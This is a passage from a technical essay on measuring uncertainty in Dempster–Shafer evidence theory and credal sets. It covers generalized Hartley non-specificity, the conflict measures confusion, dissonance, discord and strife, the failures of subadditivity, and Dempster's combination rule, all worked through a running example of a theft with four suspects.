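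Two other claims go further than the text. One, made by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, is that Yager drew the distinction within a credal set. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* repeats this, citing the 2008 reprint as "Yager (2008)". Yager does not mention sets of probability distributions. Both of his formulas take masses as input, and some credal sets do not come from any mass function, such as the one for two coin tosses whose connection is unknown. Abellán and Moral applied the distinction to credal sets in general. They assumed that these sets have the same two sources of uncertainty, and extended a logarithmic measure of non-specificity to cover them.

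The other claim is that aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) "are also called conflict and non-specificity". Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *probly*, their paper on a software package for uncertainty in machine learning, and cite Yager's 1983 paper in support. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also match the two pairs, but do not attribute the match to Yager.

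Yager does not distinguish between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. In his account, a frame contains one "special element" that the reasoner is trying to identify. His example is a person's age, which someone might believe to lie in the set "young". The age is already fixed, so any dissonance in the evidence about it comes from the reasoner's lack of knowledge. Abellán and Moral likewise describe both types of uncertainty in evidence theory, randomness and non-specificity, as "due to lack of knowledge".

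## How is non-specificity measured?

Yager averaged 1/|A| over the focal sets, but the field settled on the average of log₂ |A|. Higashi and Klir introduced this measure for possibility distributions under the name U-uncertainty, and Dubois and Prade published the general version in 1985. Harmanec considers no proposed measure of conflict fully satisfactory but writes that non-specificity was "settled relatively easily". That is fair for mass functions, but researchers still disagree about how to measure non-specificity for credal sets that do not come from a mass function.

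### From possibility distributions to all evidence

U-uncertainty is the average Hartley measure of the sets π_α, which contain the answers graded at least α:

U(π) = ∫ log₂ |π_α| dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

For Yager's example, in which the four suspects have grades of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives

U = 0.2 × log₂ 4 + 0.3 × log₂ 3 + 0.2 × log₂ 2 + 0.3 × log₂ 1 ≈ 1.08 bits.

As with specificity, the weights are the masses of the equivalent consonant evidence. Dubois and Prade kept the weighted average and dropped the condition that the sets be nested:

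N(m) = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|.

This is the generalised Hartley measure, or GH. In the theft, it is the uncertainty the investigator should expect to remain after learning which page of the register is current. If an informant with reliability 0.8 names a, N is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits. If the same informant says only that a or b did it, N is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

### Why the logarithm?

The two averages can rank evidence differently. Suppose an informant who is reliable only to degree 0.4 names a, so that m({a}) = 0.4 and m(Ω) = 0.6. The specificity of this tip is 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for body (2), in which both pages list a and b. The tip is therefore more specific by Yager's measure, but it is less specific by N, which is 1.2 bits for the tip and 1 bit for body (2). Neither ranking is wrong. Specificity is the chance of guessing the thief once we know whether the informant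 is reliable, which is slightly higher with the tip. N gives more weight to the 60% chance of still having four suspects.

Averaging other functions of |A| would give reasonable measures too. Bronevich and Lepskiy (2007), in *Measuring Uncertainty with Imprecision Indices*, require only that a measure be 0 for a probability distribution, be 1 for total ignorance, and never fall when the evidence becomes less precise. They show that averaging φ(|A|)/φ(n), for a frame of n answers, meets these requirements if φ is smooth, φ(1) = 0, and the derivatives of φ alternate in sign, starting with a non-negative one. The logarithm qualifies, as does 1 − 1/|A|, whose average is 1 minus Yager's measure. So does |A| − 1, which leads to the average size of the focal sets, another measure that Dubois and Prade proposed.

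Additivity singles out the logarithm. If one question has 4 possible answers and an unrelated question has 3, there are 12 combinations, and the uncertainty about both questions should be the sum of their separate uncertainties. Let f(n) be the uncertainty of n possible answers, and require that f(mn) = f(m) + f(n), that f never decrease, and that f(2) = 1. For any positive whole number k, nᵏ lies between two successive powers of 2, say 2ʲ and 2ʲ⁺¹. Since f(nᵏ) = k f(n), both f(n) and log₂ n lie between j/k and (j + 1)/k. We can make k as large as we like, so f(n) must equal log₂ n.

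This argument covers plain sets. For evidence with several focal sets, we also have to decide what to average. We could average 1/|A| and then take the logarithm, which gives −log₂ S, or 0.86 bits for the four grades above. That measure is additive too, because the specificities of unrelated questions multiply. But it fails subadditivity, the further requirement that the uncertainty about two questions together must not exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each.

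To see the failure, suppose the investigator also wants to know whether the thief left by the front or the back door. One page of the register lists only a and mentions no door. The other lists a and b and records that whoever held the card left by the front. Each page leaves two possible combinations of person and door, so −log₂ S is 1 bit. For the person alone, the pages leave {a} and {a,b}, so S = 3/4 and −log₂ S = 0.42 bits. The door alone also gives 0.42 bits. Treating the two questions separately therefore reduces the total uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.83, although it adds no information. N gives 1 bit for the combination and half a bit for each question, so the total stays the same.

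N is always subadditive on mass functions. A joint focal set A leaves open a set of answers A₁ to the first question and a set A₂ to the second. Every combination in A pairs a member of A₁ with a member of A₂, so |A| ≤ |A₁| × |A₂| and log₂ |A| ≤ log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂|. Averaging over the focal sets gives the result. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, each joint focal set A contains every combination of members of A₁ and A₂, and its mass is the product of their masses. The inequality then becomes an equality, and N is additive.

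The other standard properties of N are easier to see. N is 0 exactly when the evidence is Bayesian, because a set with one member contributes nothing and a larger set contributes a positive amount. Klir gives the narrower condition that a single answer is certain, but says later in the same paper that N is 0 for every probability distribution. Moving mass from a set to a larger set that contains it never lowers N. The maximum, log₂ n, occurs only for vacuous evidence, because an average cannot exceed its largest term and only the whole frame has n members. Dubois and Prade took this for granted, and *On Inequalities Bounding Imprecision and Nonspecificity Measures of Uncertainty* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2022) gives two full proofs.

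Harmanec requires total uncertainty to be subadditive because splitting a problem in two can lose knowledge of how the parts depend on each other, which should increase uncertainty. But he regards the separate amounts of non-specificity and conflict as descriptions of the quality of the evidence, and doubts that such descriptions have to be subadditive.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Ramer's *Uniqueness of information measure in the theory of evidence* (1987) shows that additivity, subadditivity and symmetry determine the form of an uncertainty measure "in essence". Symmetry means that renaming the answers does not change the measured uncertainty. A complete characterisation also requires assuming either continuity or a branching rule for calculating uncertainty in stages.

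The extra assumptions matter because the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set is also symmetric, additive and subadditive for mass functions, yet it gives 1 bit to body (1), where N gives 0. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2021) make the choice between the two measures explicit in *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets*. Under a longer list of axioms, one still has to fix two values: the uncertainty of two possible answers about which nothing more is known, and the uncertainty of two equally probable answers. If the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, GH is the only measure that satisfies the axioms. If both are 1 bit, the largest entropy satisfies them. The theorem therefore shows that GH is the only well-behaved choice if one has already decided that a probability distribution should count as having no uncertainty, but it doesn't show that GH is the right measure of uncertainty.

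In *On the uniqueness of possibilistic measure of uncertainty and information* (1987), Klir and Mariano proved that U-uncertainty is the only measure for possibility distributions that satisfies their axioms. All but one of these axioms correspond to axioms for Shannon entropy. A reviewer thought some of Klir and Mariano's axioms were too strong, and pointed out that the proof covers only finite sets and does not show that every axiom is necessary.

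*Classification of possibilistic uncertainty and information functions* (1987) shows how much depends on one assumption. Sort the grades so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ = 1. There is a whole family of measures of the form

V = z(p₁) log₂ n + [z(p₂) − z(p₁)] log₂ (n − 1) + [z(p₃) − z(p₂)] log₂ (n − 2) + …,

where z is any increasing function with z(0) = 0 and z(1) = 1. Choosing z(p) = p gives U-uncertainty. Choosing z(p) = p² gives 0.65 bits instead of 1.08 for the grades 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. To exclude the second choice, one has to assume linearity. If two answers have grades p and 1, V is z(p) bits, and linearity requires that z(p + q) = z(p) + z(q), which forces z(p) = p.

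It is not obvious why grades of possibility should add up in this way. The assumption is more natural for masses, which are shares of a total belief of 1, and Klir gives this as his reason for using them as weights.

The theorems also don't cover continuous quantities, such as the time of the theft, whose possible values can't be counted. Klir and Yuan proposed a measure for convex sets of points in space, which reduces to log₂ (1 + L) for an interval of length L. The result depends on the unit. An interval of one hour has 1 bit of non-specificity if L is in hours and 5.93 bits if it is in minutes. To avoid this, Klir rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on the range chosen for the variable.

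### Extending the measure to credal sets

A credal set that does not come from a mass function has no masses to average. Abellán and Moral solved this in 1999 by constructing some. They first find the lowest probability that any distribution in the credal set C gives to each proposition:

f(A) = min p(A), over all p in C.

They then treat these numbers as beliefs and solve for the masses with the Möbius inverse, the usual formula from evidence theory. Finally, they add up m(A) log₂ |A| as before. If the credal set comes from a mass function, this procedure recovers that function and the result is N. Otherwise some of the masses can be negative, so the sum is no longer an ordinary average. Abellán and Moral nevertheless prove that the sum is never negative and never falls when the credal set grows.

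They had first tried volume, assuming that a larger set of admissible distributions (a credal set) is less specific. With three possible answers, the distributions form a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If we know only that the truth is one of two answers, the credal set is an edge of the triangle. An edge has no area, so a measure based on area would give 0, but the Hartley measure is 1 bit.

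Measuring segments by length and triangles by area makes non-specificity jump where it should change smoothly. Abellán and Moral consider the segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), and add a third corner at (0, 0.5 − δ, 0.5 + δ) to make a thin triangle. As δ approaches 0, the triangle shrinks to the segment, so its non-specificity should approach the segment's, which should not be 0, but its area approaches 0. Volume also depends on whether the frame includes irrelevant answers. Total ignorance between a and b fills the whole space of distributions on {a, b}, but if we add an impossible third suspect to the frame, the same ignorance has zero area.

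### A segment and a polygon with the same value

GH on credal sets has a weakness of its own, because different sets can have the same lowest probabilities. In body (4) of the theft, one page lists a and b and the other lists b and c. Its credal set, leaving out d, who is on neither page, is a four-sided polygon. One corner is certainty that b did it, and the other three are even splits between a and b, b and c, and a and c. Abellán and Moral compare a polygon of this form with one of its diagonals, the segment from certainty about b to the even split between a and c. Every distribution on the segment makes a and c equally probable.

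In both sets, the lowest probability is 1/2 for {a,b} and for {b,c}, and 0 for {a,c} and for each single suspect. The masses are therefore 1/2 on {a,b} and 1/2 on {b,c}, so GH is 1 bit for both the segment and the polygon.

Abellán and Moral defend this result. On the segment, belief can move from b to the other two suspects at the same time, half to each. In the polygon, one half can move before the other. The same belief moves between the same starting and end points in both cases, so they see no additional imprecision and attribute the difference between the sets to randomness. They add that N already gives equal values to credal sets of very different sizes. N is 1 bit when the truth is certain to be one of two particular answers, and also when the evidence puts mass 1/3 on each of the three possible pairs, though the first credal set is a segment and the second is a hexagon.

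The defence is not convincing. For a bet that pays 1 if a is the thief and loses 1 if c is, every distribution on the segment gives an expected value of exactly 0, whereas distributions in the polygon give values anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Knowing that a and c are equally probable therefore fixes the expected value of this bet, which seems to be a gain in precision. The comparison with the hexagon doesn't support the defence, because neither of those two credal sets contains the other, while the segment lies strictly inside the polygon. The usual measures of randomness don't reflect the difference either. Both the segment and the polygon contain certainty about b and the uniform distribution over a, b and c, so the smallest entropy is 0 bits and the largest is 1.58 bits in each.

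GH measures only how imprecise the evidence is about the probabilities of single propositions, and the segment and the polygon are alike in that respect. Someone who needs only the bounds on those probabilities loses nothing by using GH. The alternatives are no better in general at separating nested sets. Bronevich and Rozenberg compare four measures, including the difference between the largest and smallest entropy, which Abellán and Moral proposed in 2005. None of the four always gives a higher value to a strictly larger credal set.

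### Losing subadditivity

Abellán and Moral originally claimed that GH remains subadditive on all credal sets. They withdrew the claim in a footnote to their 2005 paper, having found an error in the proof. Two tosses of a fair coin with an unknown connection, the earlier example of a credal set without a mass function, are enough to refute it, and Bronevich and Rozenberg work through the same set in abstract form. Each toss by itself has a single admissible distribution, so its non-specificity is 0. For the two together, the Möbius inverse gives 1/2 to four of the six pairs of outcomes, −1/2 to each of the four triples and 1 to the whole frame. Hence

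GH = 4 × 1/2 × log₂ 2 − 4 × 1/2 × log₂ 3 + log₂ 4 ≈ 0.83 bits,

which exceeds 0 + 0.

Another anomaly is that non-specificity can increase when we ask a simpler question. Suppose we want to know only whether the two tosses match. Any probability of a match from 0 to 1 is admissible, so the non-specificity is 1 bit. For the full outcome it is only 0.83 bits, even though the full outcome would tell us whether the tosses match. This cannot happen with a mass function, because merging answers never makes a focal set larger.

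A subadditive measure would have to give the pair of tosses 0 bits and so miss the imprecision. Bronevich and Lepskiy conclude that no measure on lower probabilities can be both subadditive and sensitive to every loss of precision. Abellán and Moral responded by dropping subadditivity as a requirement for credal sets, and Bronevich and Rozenberg also consider it less important than sensitivity. Putting sensitivity first seems right here, because all the ignorance is about how the tosses are connected, and we miss it if we ask about each toss separately. Harmanec argued that splitting a problem can lose knowledge about a connection, but we have no such knowledge in this example.

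*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) lists six axioms for measures of epistemic uncertainty, including subadditivity, and states that GH satisfies all of them. GH is subadditive for mass functions, but the coin example shows that it is not subadditive for lower probabilities, the setting in which the paper formulates the axioms. On credal sets, GH can also exceed the largest entropy in the set, which makes it awkward to treat as one part of a total. Bronevich and Rozenberg construct a case with 100 answers in which GH is 5.91 bits and the largest entropy is 5.67 bits.

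They suggest an alternative that goes back to Hartley's idea of counting. Two distributions fully contradict each other if no answer has positive probability under both. The new measure is the logarithm of the largest number of distributions in the credal set that all fully contradict one another. It gives 1 bit for the two coin tosses, and it never rises when the question becomes coarser. But it can be 0 for evidence that is clearly imprecise. If three equally likely pages list suspects a and b, b and c, and a and c, every admissible distribution gives positive probability to at least two suspects, so any two distributions overlap. The new measure is 0 bits in this case, while N is 1.

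### The cost of the calculation

The sum in GH runs over every non-empty subset of the frame. Subsets with one member contribute nothing, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 terms for n answers. That is 11 terms for four suspects, 1,013 for ten answers and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Most of the masses are often zero. Body (4) needs only two terms, and consonant evidence needs at most n, because no more than n sets can be nested. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when someone starts from a credal set, because they have to find the lowest probability of every subset before they know which masses are zero. Chau and colleagues, who work with classification problems of up to 100 classes, describe the exact calculation as intractable when the number of classes is large.

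## How is conflict within a body of evidence measured?

Shannon entropy is the average of −log₂ p(x), so to extend it to sets we must choose a replacement for p(x). In a probability distribution, p(x) equals the mass, belief and plausibility of {x}. For larger sets, these three numbers can differ. In body (4) of the theft, where one page of the register lists a and b and the other lists b and c, the pair {a,b} has mass 1/2, belief 1/2 and plausibility 1. All three choices reduce to Shannon entropy when the evidence is Bayesian, so we cannot use agreement with Shannon to decide which one is right.

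The same problem arises outside evidence theory. In *An axiomatic approach to the definition of the entropy of a discrete Choquet capacity*, Kojadinovic, Marichal and Roubens (2004) discuss three entropies for a wide class of set functions that includes belief functions. Adding the answers to a set one at a time raises belief in the set by some amount at each step. These amounts form a probability distribution, which can depend on the order in which the answers are added. The three entropies are the smallest of the distributions' entropies, the average of their entropies, and the entropy of the average distribution. If the evidence is Bayesian, every order gives the same distribution, so the three entropies are equal. For body (4) they are 0, 0.67 and 1.5 bits.

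In evidence theory, four proposals from 1982 to 1992 received most of the attention. Harmanec points out that they share one form:

conflict = −Σ m(A) log₂ [Σ m(B) w(A,B)],

where the outer sum runs over the focal sets A and the inner sum over all focal sets B, including A. The weight w(A,B) lies between 0 and 1 and is the degree to which the claim B agrees with the claim A. The proposals differ only in this weight.

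### Confusion and dissonance

Ulrich Höhle made the first attempt in 1982, with a measure now called confusion:

C(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Bel(A).

The weight is 1 if B implies A and 0 otherwise, so any claim that fails to imply A counts fully against it. In body (4), neither pair contains the other, so each has belief 1/2 and confusion is 1 bit. Confusion is also 1 bit for body (3), where the two pages have no suspect in common, so it does not distinguish partial overlap from complete contradiction.

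Confusion can also exceed log₂ n, the maximum Shannon entropy for n answers. Suppose the register had six equally likely pages, one for each pair of the four suspects. Each pair has belief 1/6, so confusion is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which is more than the maximum Shannon entropy of 2 bits for four suspects. Harmanec says that dissonance, Yager's measure, is the one with the wrong range. This looks like a slip, since dissonance never exceeds log₂ n, as proved earlier.

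Dissonance replaces belief with plausibility, so its weight is 1 whenever A and B share at least one answer. It errs in the opposite direction from confusion. Body (4) and the register with three overlapping pairs both have zero dissonance.

### Discord

Klir and Ramer (1991), in *Uncertainty in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper first published in 1990, found the existing measures of conflict deficient and proposed a new one, discord:

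D(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ [Σ m(B) |A ∩ B| / |B|].

The weight is now the fraction of B that lies inside A. It is 1 if B implies A, 0 if the two sets are disjoint, and between 0 and 1 if only part of B lies inside A. For the pair {a,b} in body (4), the page listing a and b contributes 1/2. The page listing b and c contributes 1/2 × 1/2, because one of its two suspects is in {a,b}. The inner sum is 3/4 for both {a,b} and {b,c}, so discord is −log₂ (3/4), or 0.415 bits.

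The inner sum is at least the belief in A and at most its plausibility, so discord always lies between dissonance and confusion. Discord is additive for independent questions and ranges from 0 to log₂ n.

The inner sum is the probability that A receives when the mass of every focal set is divided equally among its members. This makes the sum easy to interpret, but it is also a weakness, because nothing in the register makes b and c equally probable on the page that lists them both, and the main attraction of evidence theory was that it did not require such assumptions. A defender could reply that the equal division only measures the size of an overlap and commits nobody to a belief about b or c. That seems fair as long as nobody uses the number as a probability.

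### Strife

Two years later, Klir and Parviz found what they considered a conceptual defect in discord. In their example, one piece of evidence is that Joe is between 15 and 17, and another is that he is a teenager. Four of the seven teenage ages lie outside the narrower range, so under discord the claim "teenager" conflicts with the claim "15 to 17" to degree 4/7. But anyone between 15 and 17 is a teenager, so the broader claim should not count against the narrower one.

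In the opposite direction, they think there is some conflict. "Teenager" does not imply "15 to 17", and it leaves open four ages that the narrower claim excludes. They therefore divide the overlap by the size of A instead of B, and call the result strife:

ST(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ [Σ m(B) |A ∩ B| / |A|].

Here the inner sum equals the average plausibility of the single answers in A. In body (4), a has plausibility 1/2 and b has plausibility 1, so the average for {a,b} is 3/4 and strife is again 0.415 bits. Discord and strife can differ only if the focal sets have different sizes.

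| Evidence about the four suspects | Confusion | Dissonance | Discord | Strife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2) Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3) Disjoint pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4) Overlapping pairs | 1 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Three pairs: ab, bc, ac | 1.585 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| All six pairs | 2.585 | 0.263 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested: 0.8 on {a}, 0.2 on {a,b} | 0.258 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
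| Informant: 0.8 on {a}, 0.2 on Ω | 0.258 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.264 |

All values are in bits. In the last row, strife is slightly higher than confusion, whereas discord can never exceed confusion. The upper bound for strife is another measure, which Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026), in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, call Dubois and Prade's entropy-like index. This index gives B a weight of 1 if B contains A, and 0 otherwise.

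Klir and Parviz's correction, strife, is less of an improvement on discord than it first appears. If each claim about Joe has mass 1/2, discord and strife are both 0.24 bits. The conflict is assigned to the narrower claim in discord and to the broader one in strife. The correction also leaves open whether two claims that can both be true should count as conflicting at all.

Klir later said that the choice between the two measures depends on what a set means. A set of languages can stand for the claim that Joe's native language is one of them, or for the claim that Joe speaks all of them. Strife is appropriate for the first kind of claim, which is stronger when the set is smaller, and discord for the second, which is stronger when the set is larger, because someone who speaks five languages also speaks any three of them. Exactly one answer in a frame is true, so by Klir's criterion strife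 is the better choice for every example in the table.

There are other ways to measure conflict that abandon the shared form, and some abandon Shannon too. George and Pal, whose 1996 proposal Harmanec describes, started with requirements for the conflict between two focal sets and proved that only one function satisfied them:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

They then averaged it over all pairs of focal sets, weighting each pair by the product of its masses. This gives 1/2 for bodies (1) and (3), and 1/3 for body (4). For a probability distribution it gives 1 − Σ p(x)², which is a recognised measure of spread but is not additive and differs from Shannon entropy. *A numerical comparative study of uncertainty measures in the Dempster–Shafer evidence theory* (Urbani, Gasparini and Brunelli, 2023) also notes that several measures of conflict do not coincide with Shannon entropy on probabilities.

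### Does nested evidence contain conflict?

The focal sets in each of the last two rows of the table are nested, so these rows represent possibility distributions. They contain no conflict by Yager's measure, but a little by discord and strife.

Take the body with mass 0.8 on {a} and 0.2 on {a,b}. For discord, the inner sum is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9 for {a} and 1 for {a,b}, so

D = −0.8 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.12 bits.

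For strife, the inner sum is 1 for {a} and 0.8/2 + 0.2 = 0.6 for {a,b}, so

ST = −0.2 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.15 bits.

If a is the thief, both claims are true. Nothing in this evidence counts against a. It only fails to rule out b, which the generalised Hartley measure already counts as 0.2 bits of non-specificity. If conflict means support for answers that cannot all be right, Yager's value of zero is better here, and discord and strife seem to measure how much the claims differ in breadth.

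An additive measure of conflict that gives a positive value to every partial overlap must also give a positive value to some nested evidence. Suppose the evidence about the thief is nested, with {a} inside {a,b}, and independent evidence about the exit is nested too, with "front door" inside "front or back". When we combine the two, the focal sets include "a, by either door" and "a or b, by the front door". These overlap, but neither contains the other. An additive measure that gives 0 to each of the two original bodies must also give 0 to the combination, despite this partial overlap.

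A possible compromise is to count partial overlap as conflict only if no answer lies in every focal set. Body (4) would then contain no conflict, because b is on both pages, but the register with three overlapping pairs would contain some. Some later writers measure conflict by the smallest Shannon entropy in the credal set, which is positive exactly when no answer lies in every focal set.

The largest discord that a possibility distribution can have increases with the number of answers, n. Klir and Parviz report that Geer and Klir estimated in 1991 that it converges to 0.892 bits, and they give the same limit for strife. Non-specificity can reach log₂ n, which has no limit, so conflict would be negligible by comparison in possibilistic problems with many answers.

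The conclusion is right, but the estimate is too low. For example, five nested sets can have 1, 100, 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸ members, each with mass 0.2. Each set is tiny compared with the next, so when discord is calculated, a larger set adds almost nothing to the inner sum of a smaller one. The five inner sums are close to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Discord is the average of their negative logarithms, 0.93 bits, which is above 0.892. Strife has the same value because its inner sums are the same in reverse order. Ten sets with mass 0.1 each and the same spacing give 1.14 bits.

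The actual limit is log₂ e, or 1.44 bits. For nested sets, the inner sum in discord is at least the total mass of A and the sets inside it. Replacing the inner sums with these running totals cannot lower discord, and it turns discord into a sum of rectangles under the curve −log₂ x between 0 and 1. The area under that curve is log₂ e. The same argument works for strife if we add up the masses from the outermost set inwards. Geer and Klir's figure may still be about right for smaller frames. Even in the example with five sets, 0.93 bits of conflict is small compared with 13.3 bits of non-specificity.

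### The failure of subadditivity

Discord and strife meet most of the usual requirements. They reduce to Shannon entropy for Bayesian evidence, are additive, and stay between 0 and log₂ n. But like confusion and dissonance, they are not subadditive, so the conflict measured for two questions together can exceed the sum of the conflicts measured for each separately.

We can restate Klir and Parviz's counterexample for strife as a register with two equally likely pages. One page lists a and b but no door. The other records that either a left by the front or b left by the back. Strife for person and door together is 0.5 × (log₂ 4 − log₂ 3), or 0.21 bits. Strife is 0 for the person alone, since both pages allow either a or b, and 0 for the door alone, since both allow either front or back.

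This case is open to the objection that nested evidence contains no conflict, because the second page's claim lies inside the first page's. Klir's counterexample from 1999 avoids that objection. One page records that a left by the front or b by the back, and the other records that b left by the front or a by the back. The two claims are disjoint and equally likely, so each of the four measures gives 1 bit. Yet the pages agree completely on who might have left and on which door might have been used, so each question taken separately has 0 bits of conflict. Any measure that gives 1 bit to two equally likely disjoint claims and 0 to a single claim must therefore fail subadditivity.

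The failure matters in practice because Jiroušek and Kratochvíl, in *A tribute to Klir's research on entropy for belief functions*, want an entropy that can support a theory of information for belief functions. In probability theory, the information that two variables share is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. With any of the four conflict measures as the entropy, the person and the door in Klir's example would share 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit of information. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl would also like the shared information to be 0 only when the variables are independent, but none of the 24 entropies they examined, including the subadditive ones, has that property.

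Klir responded to the counterexample by asking whether conflict alone needs to be subadditive. When the questions are separated, conflict falls to zero but non-specificity rises from 1 bit to 2, so the two sum to 2 bits either way. In this example, it would be enough for the total to be subadditive.

The totals also fail. Suppose the register has three equally likely pages. One records that a left by the front door, another lists b without a door, and the third records that a or b left by the back. Non-specificity is 2/3 of a bit for person and door together and 1/3 for each separately, so the joint value equals the sum of the separate ones. Strife is 1.195 bits for the two together and 0.585 for each separately, so its joint value is larger than the sum. Adding non-specificity and strife therefore gives 1.86 bits when person and door are considered together and 1.84 when they are considered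 separately. With dissonance in place of strife, the totals are 1.58 and 1.45 bits.

These pages cause no trouble for discord, but Klir and Parviz say that Jiřina Vejnarová had already shown in 1991 that the sum of non-specificity and discord is not subadditive, which was one reason they looked for a replacement. Arthur Ramer then found counterexamples to the subadditivity of the sum of non-specificity and strife. Klir and Parviz reported his examples but described them as rare and the violations as very small. One could tolerate a violation of 0.025 bits in a total of nearly 2, but Klir and Parviz were not willing to drop the subadditivity requirement for discord and said they could find no argument that would justify doing so.

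Klir tried once more in 1999. His new candidate uses only the beliefs and plausibilities of single answers:

SL = −(1/c) Σ [Bel({x}) log₂ Bel({x}) + Pl({x}) log₂ Pl({x})],

where c is the sum of all these beliefs and plausibilities. He wrote that it had so far withstood extensive testing of subadditivity. A small counterexample exists even for two independent questions. Let the evidence about the thief have mass 0.8 on {a} and 0.2 on {a,b}, and let the evidence about the door have mass 0.8 on "front" and 0.2 on "front or back". SL is 0.361 bits for each question, or 0.722 in all, but 0.734 for the two together. Non-specificity is the same either way, so adding it does not help. This candidate isn't even additive, a requirement that the four older measures satisfy.

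The difficulty remained after Klir's search. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, rescale the plausibilities of the single answers so that they sum to 1, and use the Shannon entropy of the result as the conflict part of a total. They agree that subadditivity is important, but they give an example in which their total violates it, with 2.35 bits for two questions together and 2.32 for the two separately. Their conflict term is also 1 bit for body (2), because both pages list a and b and the rescaled plausibilities are therefore 1/2 and 1/2. It is hard to see what is in conflict when the two pages agree.

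According to Klir, researchers had largely given up looking for a separate measure of conflict by the early 1990s, after what he calls a long and "often frustrating" search. They turned to measuring total uncertainty directly, and around the middle of the decade several groups arrived at the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set, which has all the required properties. This measure does not separate conflict from non-specificity. Klir explains in his 2007 tutorial that later definitions start from this total and then define conflict, which is either what remains after subtracting non-specificity or the smallest Shannon entropy in the credal set.

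## How does conflict between sources differ?

Klir wanted to measure conflict within a single body of evidence, not disagreement between separate bodies, such as the statements of two witnesses. In body (3) of the theft, one page of the register lists a and b and the other lists c and d, but the pages are alternatives, so nobody expects both to be right. Suppose instead that one witness clears c and d, leaving a and b, while another clears a and b, leaving c and d. Neither statement contains conflict, since each has a single focal set, but the witnesses cannot both be right if the thief is one of the four suspects.

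### Dempster's rule

The usual way to combine two independent and reliable bodies of evidence, m₁ and m₂, is Dempster's rule. We pair each focal set B of m₁ with each focal set C of m₂ and multiply their masses. If B and C overlap, the product goes to their intersection, because the true answer must lie in both. If they are disjoint, the product is added to k, the total mass on incompatible pairs. The rule then discards k and divides the remaining masses by 1 − k, so that they again sum to 1. For every non-empty set A,

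m(A) = [1/(1 − k)] Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

For the witness and the blurred picture in the bank burglary, k is 0.48. The remaining 0.52 is split between {Smith}, which gets 0.32, and {Tony, Dick}, which gets 0.20. Dividing by 0.52 turns these into 0.62 and 0.38. If k is 1, nothing remains to divide and the rule gives no result.

After normalisation, the division by 1 − k, the combined masses also no longer show that the sources disagreed. Suppose one informant names a, another names b, and each has reliability 0.8. Then k is 0.64, and the combined masses are 0.44 on {a}, 0.44 on {b} and 0.11 on the whole frame. These are close to the masses in body (1), where one page of the register lists a and the other lists b.

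### Zadeh's two physicians

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example by Lotfi Zadeh. In the version in Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, one physician gives contusion a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Another gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. They share only the tumour diagnosis, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the conflict k is 0.9999. Normalisation raises the tumour's mass from 0.0001 to 1, which makes it certain even though both physicians thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

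Daniel defends the result on the condition that both physicians are reliable and independent. One has ruled out meningitis and the other has ruled out contusion, so only the tumour is left. This seems right. Ordinary probability theory would give the same result with these numbers, since for Bayesian evidence Dempster's rule multiplies the two physicians' probabilities for each answer and rescales.

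The zeros are the weak point, because a physician who is nearly sure of one diagnosis seldom means that another is impossible. Daniel therefore tries masses that leave some room for doubt. One physician now gives 0.89 to contusion, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.10 to the whole frame. The other gives 0.80 to meningitis, 0.01 to a tumour, 0.05 to "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 to the whole frame. The combined masses are 0.55 for contusion, 0.35 for meningitis and only 0.013 for a tumour, although k is still 0.77.

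### Why k is a poor measure of disagreement

Suppose the office keeps a second, independent register, which also gives a and b a mass of 1/2 each. The incompatible pairs are a with b and b with a, so k = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Yet the two registers agree fully, and Dempster's rule leaves the masses unchanged. Daniel (2009), in *New Approach to Conflicts within and between Belief Functions*, gives the example of two sources that both describe a die as fair, where k is 5/6. If both sources treat n answers as equally probable, k is (n − 1)/n. For 100 answers, k is 0.99, as in a milder version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1.

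Ranking pairs of sources by k can also be misleading. For example, one source might assign 0.6 to suspect a and 0.4 to suspect b, while another assigns 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b. Both favour a, and k is 0.44. If we replace the second source with one that assigns 0.40 to a and 0.45 to b, and leaves 0.15 uncommitted, the two sources favour different suspects, but k falls to 0.43.

The conflict k measures the chance that two pieces of evidence, interpreted separately, turn out to be incompatible. With two independent registers, there is an even chance that the current page of one lists a while the current page of the other lists b. This is a sensible quantity, but it depends on how the sources are related. Destercke and Burger (2012), in *Revisiting the Notion of Conflicting Belief Functions*, point out that two identical sources of this kind can have any conflict from 0 to 1. Each register's masses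 stay the same, but k is 0 if the current pages always list the same person and 1 if they always list different people.

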